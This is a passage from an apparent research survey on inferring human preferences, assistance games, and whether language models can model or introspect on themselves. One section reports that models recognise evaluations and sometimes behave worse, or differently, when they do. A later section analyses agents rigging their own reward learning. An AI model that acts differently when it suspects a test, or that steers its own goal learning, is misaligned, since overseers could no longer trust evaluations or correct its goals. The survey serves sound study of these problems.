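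Preferences that change with time cause a similar problem. Experiments suggest that people discount later rewards hyperbolically, giving a reward after a delay d a weight of 1 / (1 + kd), where k is a constant. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising at the next step −16, and enjoying the benefits a step later 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. When it is time to exercise, doing so is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they don't. Exponential discounting, with weights of γᵈ for a constant γ, is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

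*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds both ignorance and inconsistency into its model of behaviour. It distinguishes a naive person, who doesn't foresee their own change of mind, from a sophisticated one, who does. In its example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth has similar preferences but knows she would give in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

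Their learner models many possible people, who differ in their preferences, beliefs, noise level and discount rate, and in whether they are naive, sophisticated or don't discount at all. It applies Bayes' rule to all of these at once, which extends the joint inference of beliefs and goals to include biases. It often finds several good explanations for the same behavior. Beth may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have been walking to a noodle shop that she didn't know had closed.

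In another example, a person eats at the doughnut shop twice and reaches the café once, by the longer route. The learner assigns a probability of 0.59 to this person preferring the café. A learner that doesn't allow for inconsistency over time infers that the person prefers the doughnut shop and has to treat the trip to the café as a random error.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's in three experiments:

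- 120 people rated explanations of routes like Alice's and Beth's, knowing that the walker had gone to the café before and knew which places were open. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation and avoiding it.
- 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. Their three most common types of explanation were also the three that the model rated highest, and they mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation.
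- 50 people saw the three meals, and 54% inferred a preference for the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this doesn't establish that most people would agree with the model. It does suggest that many don't equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one.

These experiments test whether the model's inferences match people's, but not whether either are correct, since the walkers were imaginary. Even a correct behavioural model may not be enough to work out what is best for someone. Skalse and Abate prove that when a person discounts future rewards in any way other than exponentially, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy for them.

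### Someone who is still learning what they like

The example so far has assumed that Ana knows her own tastes. If she has just moved in and is still trying out the mugs, her early choices are weak evidence of which ones she will end up liking. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer in this situation if it sees her choices but not how much she enjoys them.

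One assumption is that Ana is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Her regret is the total reward she would have received by always using the best mug, minus what she received. The robot can then do well by guessing each morning that the best mug is the one she used the day before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the robot's total regret from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than the upper bound on hers.

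The robot can learn nothing else about her preferences from this assumption. Suppose there are four mugs and Ana uses the blue one every day. She may like only the blue one, or she may like all four equally and have no reason to switch. Her regret is zero in both cases, so if the blue mug breaks, the robot doesn't know whether she would mind having the red one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method of estimating the rewards can guarantee that its average error will shrink to zero for every no-regret learner.

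The robot can learn more if Ana is noisily rational. Suppose she chooses each mug with a probability proportional to exp(β R̂ₜ), where R̂ₜ is her current estimate of how much she likes it, and these estimates approach the truth. She will keep using the other mugs occasionally, and the robot can infer from how often she does so how much less she likes them. It can apply the logarithm formula to her choice frequencies since she moved in, because her early mistakes eventually make up only a small share of her choices. If the total error in her estimates grows like the square root of the number of choices, the robot's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error falls by nearly a factor of ten between 100 and 10,000 choices.

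The guarantee is weaker for options that Ana rarely chooses. When β is 1, the estimate of the red mug's value is lower by ln 2, or about 0.69, if she has used it once in 1,000 mornings instead of twice. The robot also has to know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that a perfectly noisy-rational person would need to estimate the value of every option exactly, which real people can't do.

### Asking a language model what someone would want

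A designer can give a language model a written description of a person's preferences and ask what that person would pay for various things, instead of observing the person's choices. Some systems fit a utility function to the answers and use it to choose for the person. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether a single utility function could reproduce such answers.

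They asked for the most a person would pay for an item, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay at most $400 for flight A and $340 for flight B, and both cost $300. Flight B should then have to become $60 cheaper to be as attractive as A. If the model's answer to the second question is $20, the two figures differ by $40, or 13% of the price.

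Ford and colleagues also tested whether the price change given directly between A and B equalled the change between A and an intermediate offer plus the change between that offer and B. Finally, they gave the items the values that best fit all the answers and measured the remaining error, assuming only that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price.

The study covered flights, apartments and hotels, with three descriptions of a person's preferences for each. Every model answered 300 questions 15 times each, so that Ford and colleagues could average out random variation. The table shows the remaining error as a percentage of the typical price. Its last two columns show how often, in 48 comparisons, answers to the two kinds of question differed by more than chance would explain, and how often they clearly favoured opposite offers.

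| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Answers differ | Opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

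No model's answers fitted a single utility function across all nine descriptions. Five models' answers failed the test on every description. Qwen's failed on only four, even though its errors for hotels were the largest. It probably failed on so few because its answers varied so much that lasting inconsistencies were hard to tell from noise. The chains of smaller steps disagreed with the direct answers in 6% to 69% of cases but rarely reversed a choice.

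For flights and apartments, the errors might not matter much unless two offers are nearly equal. For hotels, they averaged more than $100, but the hotel questions were structured differently, so the domains aren't directly comparable. The reversals are a more practical concern, because an assistant using Claude Opus 4.8 would have picked a different offer in one in eight comparisons depending on how its designer phrased the question.

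Ford and colleagues didn't collect answers from people, who are also inconsistent about what they would pay, so the study doesn't show whether the models are worse than the people they stand in for. Even a perfectly consistent model could be wrong about what someone wants.

### Learning a user's preferences over several rounds

A language model can also learn from a user's choices. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) studies models that recommend flights to a simulated user. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then shown which one the user prefers. The user assigns fixed weights to price, duration, departure time and number of stops. An ideal Bayesian assistant keeps a probability for each possible set of weights and updates these probabilities after every choice.

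The experiment compared two fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2 9B. One had learned to imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, and the other had learned from the user's true choices. The imitator agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the other model 69%. This measure favours the imitator, which was trained to agree, but its errors were also more sensible. When it did not pick the Bayesian assistant's first choice, it gave an average probability of 52% to the second choice and 17% to the last, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model.

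Probes also recovered the Bayesian assistant's beliefs about the user's weights more accurately from the imitator's activations than from those of the model trained on true choices. When the experimenters transferred these beliefs into the latter model, its recommendations improved but were still worse than the imitator's. The model trained on true choices therefore had less accurate beliefs and also used beliefs less well when choosing.

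### When to help and when to ask

An assistant that is unsure what someone wants can act on its best guess or try to find out more. The assistance game formalizes this problem. In it, a person and an assistant share a reward function, but only the person knows it. Given a model of how the person behaves, the assistant faces a POMDP in which the person's goal is part of the hidden state.

In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. The assistant predicts the player's goal and next actions, and uses these predictions to search for useful actions of its own. In tests with a simulated player, the assistant reduced the player's building actions from 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80%. A standard model-free method gave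 almost no help. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high. When the player removed a single block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues apply the same idea to conversations in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). Their system, REVOIR, uses a language model to list possible intentions and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's likely answers to a question and asks the question only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking.

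Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.88 to Ana wanting the mug and 0.12 to her wanting a bowl, as it did after she walked to the cupboard. Bringing the right object is worth 10 points and bringing the wrong one is worth 0, so bringing the mug now is worth 8.8 on average. If asking takes away 1 point and always gets a true answer, asking is worth 9, so the robot should ask. But if Ana can send the robot back for the right object, and this takes away 2 points, bringing the mug now is worth 10 − 0.12 × 2 = 9.76 on average, so the robot should bring it without asking.

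Many systems keep asking questions until they are certain enough, even about things that don't affect the decision. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with other methods on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Without examples, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, with an eleventh as many questions.

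Increasing a general-purpose model's reasoning effort didn't have the same effect. GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification on ambiguous factual questions at higher effort levels. All of these users were simulated. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it could miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

### Preferences that change

These assistants treat the user's goal as fixed during a task, but people change their minds over months. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo et al., 2026) describes the ideal response with the same two steps that the robot uses to track the mug, except that the hidden state is what the user currently wants. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that Ana takes her coffee black rather than with milk, and each person has a 10% chance of switching each year. After a year without seeing her drink coffee, the robot should be only 86% sure (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05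 × 0.1).

HabitusMem uses a language model instead of calculating these probabilities. At each request, the model rereads the history and writes a short list of beliefs about the user for a separate agent to act on. Each entry gives the supporting evidence, the situations in which it applies, and whether the user has since changed or withdrawn it. An order of oat milk for one delivery, for example, shouldn't affect later orders.

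Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem with two agents, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On multiple-choice questions about what would suit a user, Qwen3.5 scored 53.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 48.4%, each nearly 5 points higher than with the best competing memory system. Agents that read the full history scored higher, at 56.9% and 52.7%. On shopping and travel tasks, the agents with HabitusMem succeeded in all four attempts on about 13% of tasks. Even when the agents received the user's true preferences, they did so on 12% and 16% of tasks, so many failures must have had causes other than not knowing those preferences.

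Giving the writer the current request mattered most to the system's performance. Without it, accuracy on the questions fell to about 40% and 34%. The labels for evidence, scope and status added less than 2 points over plain notes. On the shopping and travel tasks, agents with plain notes succeeded in all four attempts more often, on 17% and 14% of tasks respectively. The system still has particular trouble with preferences users have withdrawn.

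## Models of oneself

The kitchen robot's plans depend on the robot itself as well as on the mug, Ana and Ben. Ana may also ask the robot what it is about to do, or why it stopped. Planning and answering each of these questions require different kinds of self-model, and an agent can have one kind without the others.

| What the self-model represents | Example in the kitchen | Test |
|---|---|---|
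| Body and abilities | How far the arm reaches, and whether it can lift the rack | Compare predicted positions and chances of success with what happens |
| Future behaviour | Which door the robot would open first if Ben were away | Ask for a prediction, then put the robot in that situation |
| Present internal states | What the robot's network is representing right now | Change the state directly and check whether the report changes to match |
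| Identity and situation | Which model runs the robot, and whether this is a real kitchen or a test | Mix real and test situations and ask which is which |

An agent can pass some of these tests without introspection, which means reporting on one's own internal states in a way that depends on those states. Ben could learn the robot's reach with a tape measure. A language model that correctly gives its name probably got it from its training data or instructions.

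### Learning the shape of a body

Engineers usually give a robot a model of its body, which becomes wrong when a joint wears out or someone fits a different gripper. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out its own structure. It moved its motors, measured how its body tilted, and searched for simulated bodies that would have given the same readings. Several simulated bodies usually matched, so it next tried a movement for which they predicted different readings. It then used the best match to find a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its self-model and found a different gait.

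More recent self-models are neural networks. In 2022 Boyuan Chen, Lipson and colleagues had a robot arm move at random in front of cameras, and trained a network to predict which parts of space the arm would fill. In simplified form, for a point x and a set of joint angles q:

f(x, q) = 1 if the body would occupy x at angles q, and 0 otherwise

A robot with such a model can check a whole path before it moves. If f gives 1 for a point inside the cupboard door at any pose along the path, the arm would hit the door, so the robot can look for another. To detect damage, the robot compares the predicted shape with what the cameras show. A mismatch that begins at the elbow suggests something is wrong there, and the robot can collect new data and update the model. The 2022 model was accurate to about 1% of the arm's workspace.

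In 2025 Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson reported a robot that learned a model of its shape and movements from brief, ordinary video of itself, without being told how its joints were connected. It too could use the model to plan, detect damage and recover.

Such a self-model is part of a transition model whose state includes the robot's own body. It can make the usual mistakes, such as confusing a camera knocked sideways with a bent arm, since both produce the same kind of mismatch. It also involves no privileged access, meaning information about oneself that an outside observer lacks, because anyone with the video and the motor commands could train the same network.

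### Knowing what one can do

An agent can misjudge its own abilities in two ways. Suppose the robot succeeds at 60% of the lifting jobs people give it. If it predicts a 90% chance of success every time, it is overconfident. If it predicts 60% every time, it is right on average but can't tell that the mug will be easier to lift than the plate rack.

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they knew the answer. The estimates partly carried over to new kinds of question, though they were less well calibrated there. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) point out that such estimates don't by themselves show introspection, because a model might have learned which questions are hard for everyone. The test is whether a model predicts its own knowledge better than a second model trained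 to predict the first model's knowledge. They describe Kadavath's results on that test as mixed but generally positive.

It is harder for a language model to predict whether it will finish a task than whether it can answer a question. In late 2025 Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut found that every model they tested overestimated its chances of success, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed.

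The models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success, so the bad decisions came mainly from bad estimates. Suppose a robot gains 10 points for carrying the rack safely and loses 20 for dropping it. If it puts its chance of success at 0.8, it expects to gain 4 points and will try. If the true chance is 0.5, it loses 5 points on average. Some models became less overconfident after seeing their own failures, but others didn't.

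### Recognising a test

A language model's situation includes whether it is dealing with a real user or an evaluation. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were tests. Given a random example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both Gemini and the people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

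A model doesn't need introspection to recognise that it is being tested, because the clues are in the text. This ability matters because the model may behave differently in a test it recognises. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when its researchers suppressed internal representations linked to recognising tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some tests.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In 2026 interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro took the unethical option in about a quarter of the cases where it identified a scenario as artificial. It tended to avoid that option if it suspected a trap, but might treat it as expected if it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model which recognises a test will look safer than it is.

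### Predicting one's own behaviour

To test self-prediction, Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts. For instance, a model was asked what the second character of its response would be if it were told to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the original prompt separately and compared its response with its prediction.

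Untrained models did little better than a baseline of always giving the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on examples of its own behaviour. They trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on sets of prompts not used in training.

| Model whose behaviour they predict | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
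|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Because each model predicted itself better than the other did, a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with extra training that included no questions about the model itself. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

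This is evidence of privileged access to behaviour. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by beginning to compute its response to "Near the summits of Mount", from which later layers of the network extract the second character. This would explain why models failed to predict the length of a response or the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a network can't compute a whole story before its first word. Self-simulation gives a model information that others lack, but doesn't require it to represent its states as its own.

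The advantage was also narrow. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would give in when a user questioned its answer, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Training in self-prediction did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge, or on tasks that required a model to coordinate with copies of itself.

A second model may also do worse simply because it is too different from the first. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for this by accounting for how similar two models' internal predictions were. The models had no special training. Their answers to questions about grammar and likely words reflected their own word probabilities no better than those of a very similar model.

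In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models not trained to predict themselves still did better, on average, on tasks about their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021). The tasks included predicting a particular word of the model's response and working out which of several similar questions had led to a given answer. They call this ability policy introspection and distinguish it from reporting on internal activity, which they did not test but describe as very limited even in large models.

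Their other experiments suggest that policy introspection can be quite simple. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to certain prompts with particular words. It then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question it had never seen in training. The model apparently used the same association to produce the word and to answer the question.

In another experiment, GPT-5.2 had to predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose once it had reasoned at length. Its predictions were closer to those later choices than its immediate answers were. But in tests on a smaller model, asking for a prediction also spread that model's attention more widely over the text. Asking for a prediction may therefore help partly by making the model consider the dilemma more carefully, which requires no self-knowledge.

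### Injecting a concept

A model's account of its present state is harder to check, because nobody can look up the right answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025, solves this by creating the state. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it read "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. He added this vector to the model's activations h at one layer, with a strength α:

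h ← h + α · v

In the prompt, researchers told the model that they could inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The order mattered because a model that had already written about the injected concept, such as bread, might have inferred the injection from its own text.

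At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The model often failed to report weak injections, and strong ones could make it write as if it were absorbed in the concept. After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

When Lindsey injected concepts before unrelated questions whose answer was no, the model didn't say yes more often, which suggests that injection doesn't simply make it more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey also invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, in case it had been claiming to detect something because this let it talk about bread. The success rate was still 18%.

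In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked the model whether it had meant to write the word. The model usually called it an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, the model was more likely to accept the word as intentional and make up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text, although that state was artificial.

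Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report of its own state must be accurate, it must depend causally on that state, and the influence must not pass through the model's own written output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, so an impulse to say "bread" isn't enough. In the successful trials, the injection experiments give good evidence for the first three conditions, but Lindsey says they give only indirect evidence for the fourth.

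### Privileged access and second-order computation

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) argues that results like these don't establish introspection in a strong sense. It sets two conditions. One is privileged access, which rules out tasks whose answer can be worked out from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, which means the model must represent its own representations, as in "my normal state has been altered".

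A report can be accurate and privileged without meeting the second condition. Suppose the robot announces "my arm is overloaded" whenever the current in its motor passes a limit. Ana can't see the current, and the announcement depends on it directly. But a wire and a switch could produce the announcement even if nothing in the robot represents its own condition as such.

Singh and colleagues first examined experiments in which a model learns to predict labels derived from its own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues had a model read sentences about good and bad behaviour, and gave each sentence one of two labels according to the activity it caused along some direction in the network. After seeing labelled examples, the model could label new sentences fairly well, so it seemed to have access to its own activity.

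But the labels were related to what the sentences said. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the words' initial representations, before the network had processed them in context, and these matched or beat the model's own predictions. When the experimenters instead chose a direction unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

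The same problem appeared in a study of conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt says, such as a prompt stating that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict, in three categories, how strongly each answer registered inside it. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time for the learned answer and 42% for the false one. A classifier given only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 57% and 50%, so neither line of work shows that models have privileged access to their own internal states.

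Concept injection does provide privileged access, because the text is the same with or without the injection. Singh and colleagues object that "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept.

They summarise the result as a frequent failure by four open-weight models to tell such prompts from injections, but the details vary:

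- Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms in normal trials. They also labelled many of the obsession prompts as injections.
- When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection. Qwen-3 mostly answered that nothing had happened.
- Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Lindsey's pattern but also failed when it had three options.
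- Qwen-2.5-72B almost never reported an intervention of any kind, so it didn't reproduce the effect in the first place.

These results undermine the claim that the models detect injections in particular, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that the models detect something about their own state. A prompt about an obsession changes a model's activations, and a person can notice feeling dizzy without knowing the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might be unable to identify where its states come from, and that a simple detector could learn to tell the two cases apart. They also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used. They conclude that the evidence is insufficient and that settling the question will require evidence about the mechanism inside the network.

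*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) applied the same standard to the claim that models can control their internal states. When a model is asked to imitate kind sentences, activity linked to kindness will rise simply because of what it writes. So Aoki and colleagues made the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, they gave it a score from 0 to 100 based on its activations, without telling it what the score measured.

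Across four models and three datasets, control was significant in some settings, but the effects were small and inconsistent. In one case, the activity rose by similar amounts whether the score rewarded a rise or a fall or was random. Lindsey had found that models represent "aquariums" more strongly when told to think about aquariums while writing something else. That instruction names the target, so the experiment doesn't meet Aoki and colleagues' standard.

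### Detection without identification

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Among intelligible responses, Qwen3-235B reported an injection up to 54% of the time, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one. If a model could read its own state, its mistakes should at least resemble the right answer, but 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the experimenters had injected.

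Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They attribute correct answers to the injection itself, which makes the model more likely to write the injected word. As evidence, they report that placing the word in the model's own earlier reply helped it name the concept much more than it helped it detect the injection. They compare the result to an influential theory of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then invent an explanation.

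Even the detection is fragile, because at many layers an injection made Qwen as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself. At one of the better layers, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections into itself more often than that, so a general tendency to say yes explains only part of the effect.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found more evidence in *Latent Introspection* that models can identify an injected concept. They injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and later asked the model about them. It reported 0.3% of injections by default and 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With nine possible concepts, its answers carried 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information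 about which one was injected. Lederman and Mahowald object that the design doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from merely becoming more likely to name it.

Models can also detect disturbances that have no content. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by either switching off random parts of a model's activations (dropout) or adding random noise to them. Without a disturbance, every model reported one at most 12.6% of the time. At the highest levels of disturbance, most models reported dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9% of the time.

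*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma3-27B detects injected concepts. By default, a group of "gate" features in later layers pushes the model towards answering no. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, each sensitive to a different kind of disturbance, which together suppress the gates. When the experimenters restored the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed gates into trials without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25% of the time. Naming the concept depended on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

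This is better evidence than behaviour alone that the reports depend on internal states through a specific mechanism. It also fits Singh and colleagues' interpretation, because a general anomaly detector would be expected to have gates that respond to many kinds of disturbance. Nobody has shown that the circuit represents the state as the model's own.

The circuit also shows why a low success rate can understate a model's ability to detect injections: models learn in training to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction in the activations linked to refusing requests, detection at one injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Before the later stages of training, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. A second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, learned to distinguish the two cases only with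 training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues got a different result with an easier question in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026). They disturbed one of nine sentences in a prompt and asked a closely related model, OLMo 3 32B, which sentence it was. Even without the later training, the model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The information needed to locate a disturbance is therefore available earlier in training, so the ability that appears late may be giving a reliable yes or no.

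The experimenters had added a vector four times as long as a typical activation, and a linear probe could find the disturbed sentence 99.1% of the time. The same kind of probe was right 37.2% of the time on the untrained network. A disturbance this large leaves traces throughout the network, so finding it is weak evidence that a model could explain its ordinary reasoning. The model's accuracy also fell to 37.7% when the experimenters injected the vector a few layers later.

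In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied a model's reports about something it had learned, without injecting anything into it. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 invented characters, each with hidden preferences about things like price and noise. They never trained it to describe these preferences. Early in training, its choices followed the preferences well, but the preferences it stated correlated only 0.25 with those its choices implied. Later the correlation reached 0.83.

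They then compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they described their choices. For each model, they measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to describing the choices. The two patterns of contribution had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. Choosing and describing both relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, whereas choosing relied most on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

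This suggests that the accurate reports and the choices had a common cause, and that the reports weren't right by coincidence. It is evidence about whether a report depends on what it describes, but it doesn't test for second-order computation. The method could be useful where nobody can check a report against behaviour, but so far it has worked only on small, artificial sets of preferences chosen by the researchers.

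## Beliefs about one's own preferences

The kitchen robot may be unsure whether its goal is to fetch Ana's mug or to be fair to Ben. If its owner wrote the goal on a note that the robot hasn't read, the robot has a belief about its goal in the same sense as it has a belief about the mug, and reading the note would correct that belief.

Perhaps the robot has no preference yet, since some agents start without a goal and come to prefer things through experience. Or it may already have a steady tendency, such as choosing light jobs over heavy ones, but describe it wrongly when Ana asks.

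### Learning a goal by asking

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that act on a reward function while they are still learning what it is. In their main example, a child has to choose between becoming a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. Banking is the easier goal, so a child who adopts it receives a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine.

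A learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) after a complete history h of actions and observations. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- A process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities.
- It is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same under every policy.
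- It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment μ, and the history merely provides evidence about μ. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. The rule "adopt the career your parent names" can be uninfluenceable, influenceable but unriggable, or riggable, depending on what the child expects its parents to answer.

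| What the child expects | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, whatever the other would say | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

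If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and asking either of them reveals it. If they answer independently, there may be no such fact. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child's choice of whom to ask then determines whether banking or medicine is the right goal, but the child can't steer towards banking because it doesn't know which parent would recommend it.

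A child that knows how each parent will answer can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask. It will ask its mother, because that leads to a reward of 10 instead of 1, even though it learns nothing by doing so. If asking her takes away 1 point under either goal, the child still asks her and ends up with 9. Asking its father would have been one point better whether the goal was to become a banker or a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts such a certain loss under all its possible goals. Every riggable process leads to such a loss under some relabelling of its reward functions.

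### The martingale property and the chess player

Unriggable learning extends the martingale property from beliefs about the world to goals. Let e(h) be the reward function the agent expects to end up with after history h. Because this is the same whatever the agent does next, every action a satisfies

e(h) = Σₒ P(o | h, a) e(h, a, o)

where o is the observation that follows. When the parents answer independently, the child's expected goal is an equal mixture of banking and medicine. After asking either parent, it moves to one of the two with equal probability, so the average stays where it was. In the riggable case, asking the mother leads to banking for certain and asking the father leads to medicine for certain. No single present expectation could equal both.

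This protects the average but allows another kind of manipulation. Suppose an agent is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, it plays white and gets a point if white wins. If the coin lands tails, it plays black and gets a point if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the sides. The chance that it will want white to win is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the agent should swap, because it then gets the point by losing, which is much easier than winning. The martingale property limits how often each goal comes up, but it doesn't stop the agent from changing which goal goes with which side.

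Armstrong and colleagues also prove that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected goals, provided that the set of possible environments is large enough. An agent that maximises expected reward would behave identically under both. But the facts that fix the goal in the uninfluenceable process can be strange. For the independent parents, the true goal could be 1.5 times the banking reward minus 0.5 times the medical reward if both would say "banker", and half of each reward if they would disagree. When the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, and their average is the banking reward. The child acts as though it were discovering a fact, but neither parent would recognise that fact as their advice.

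### What the agent would have learned

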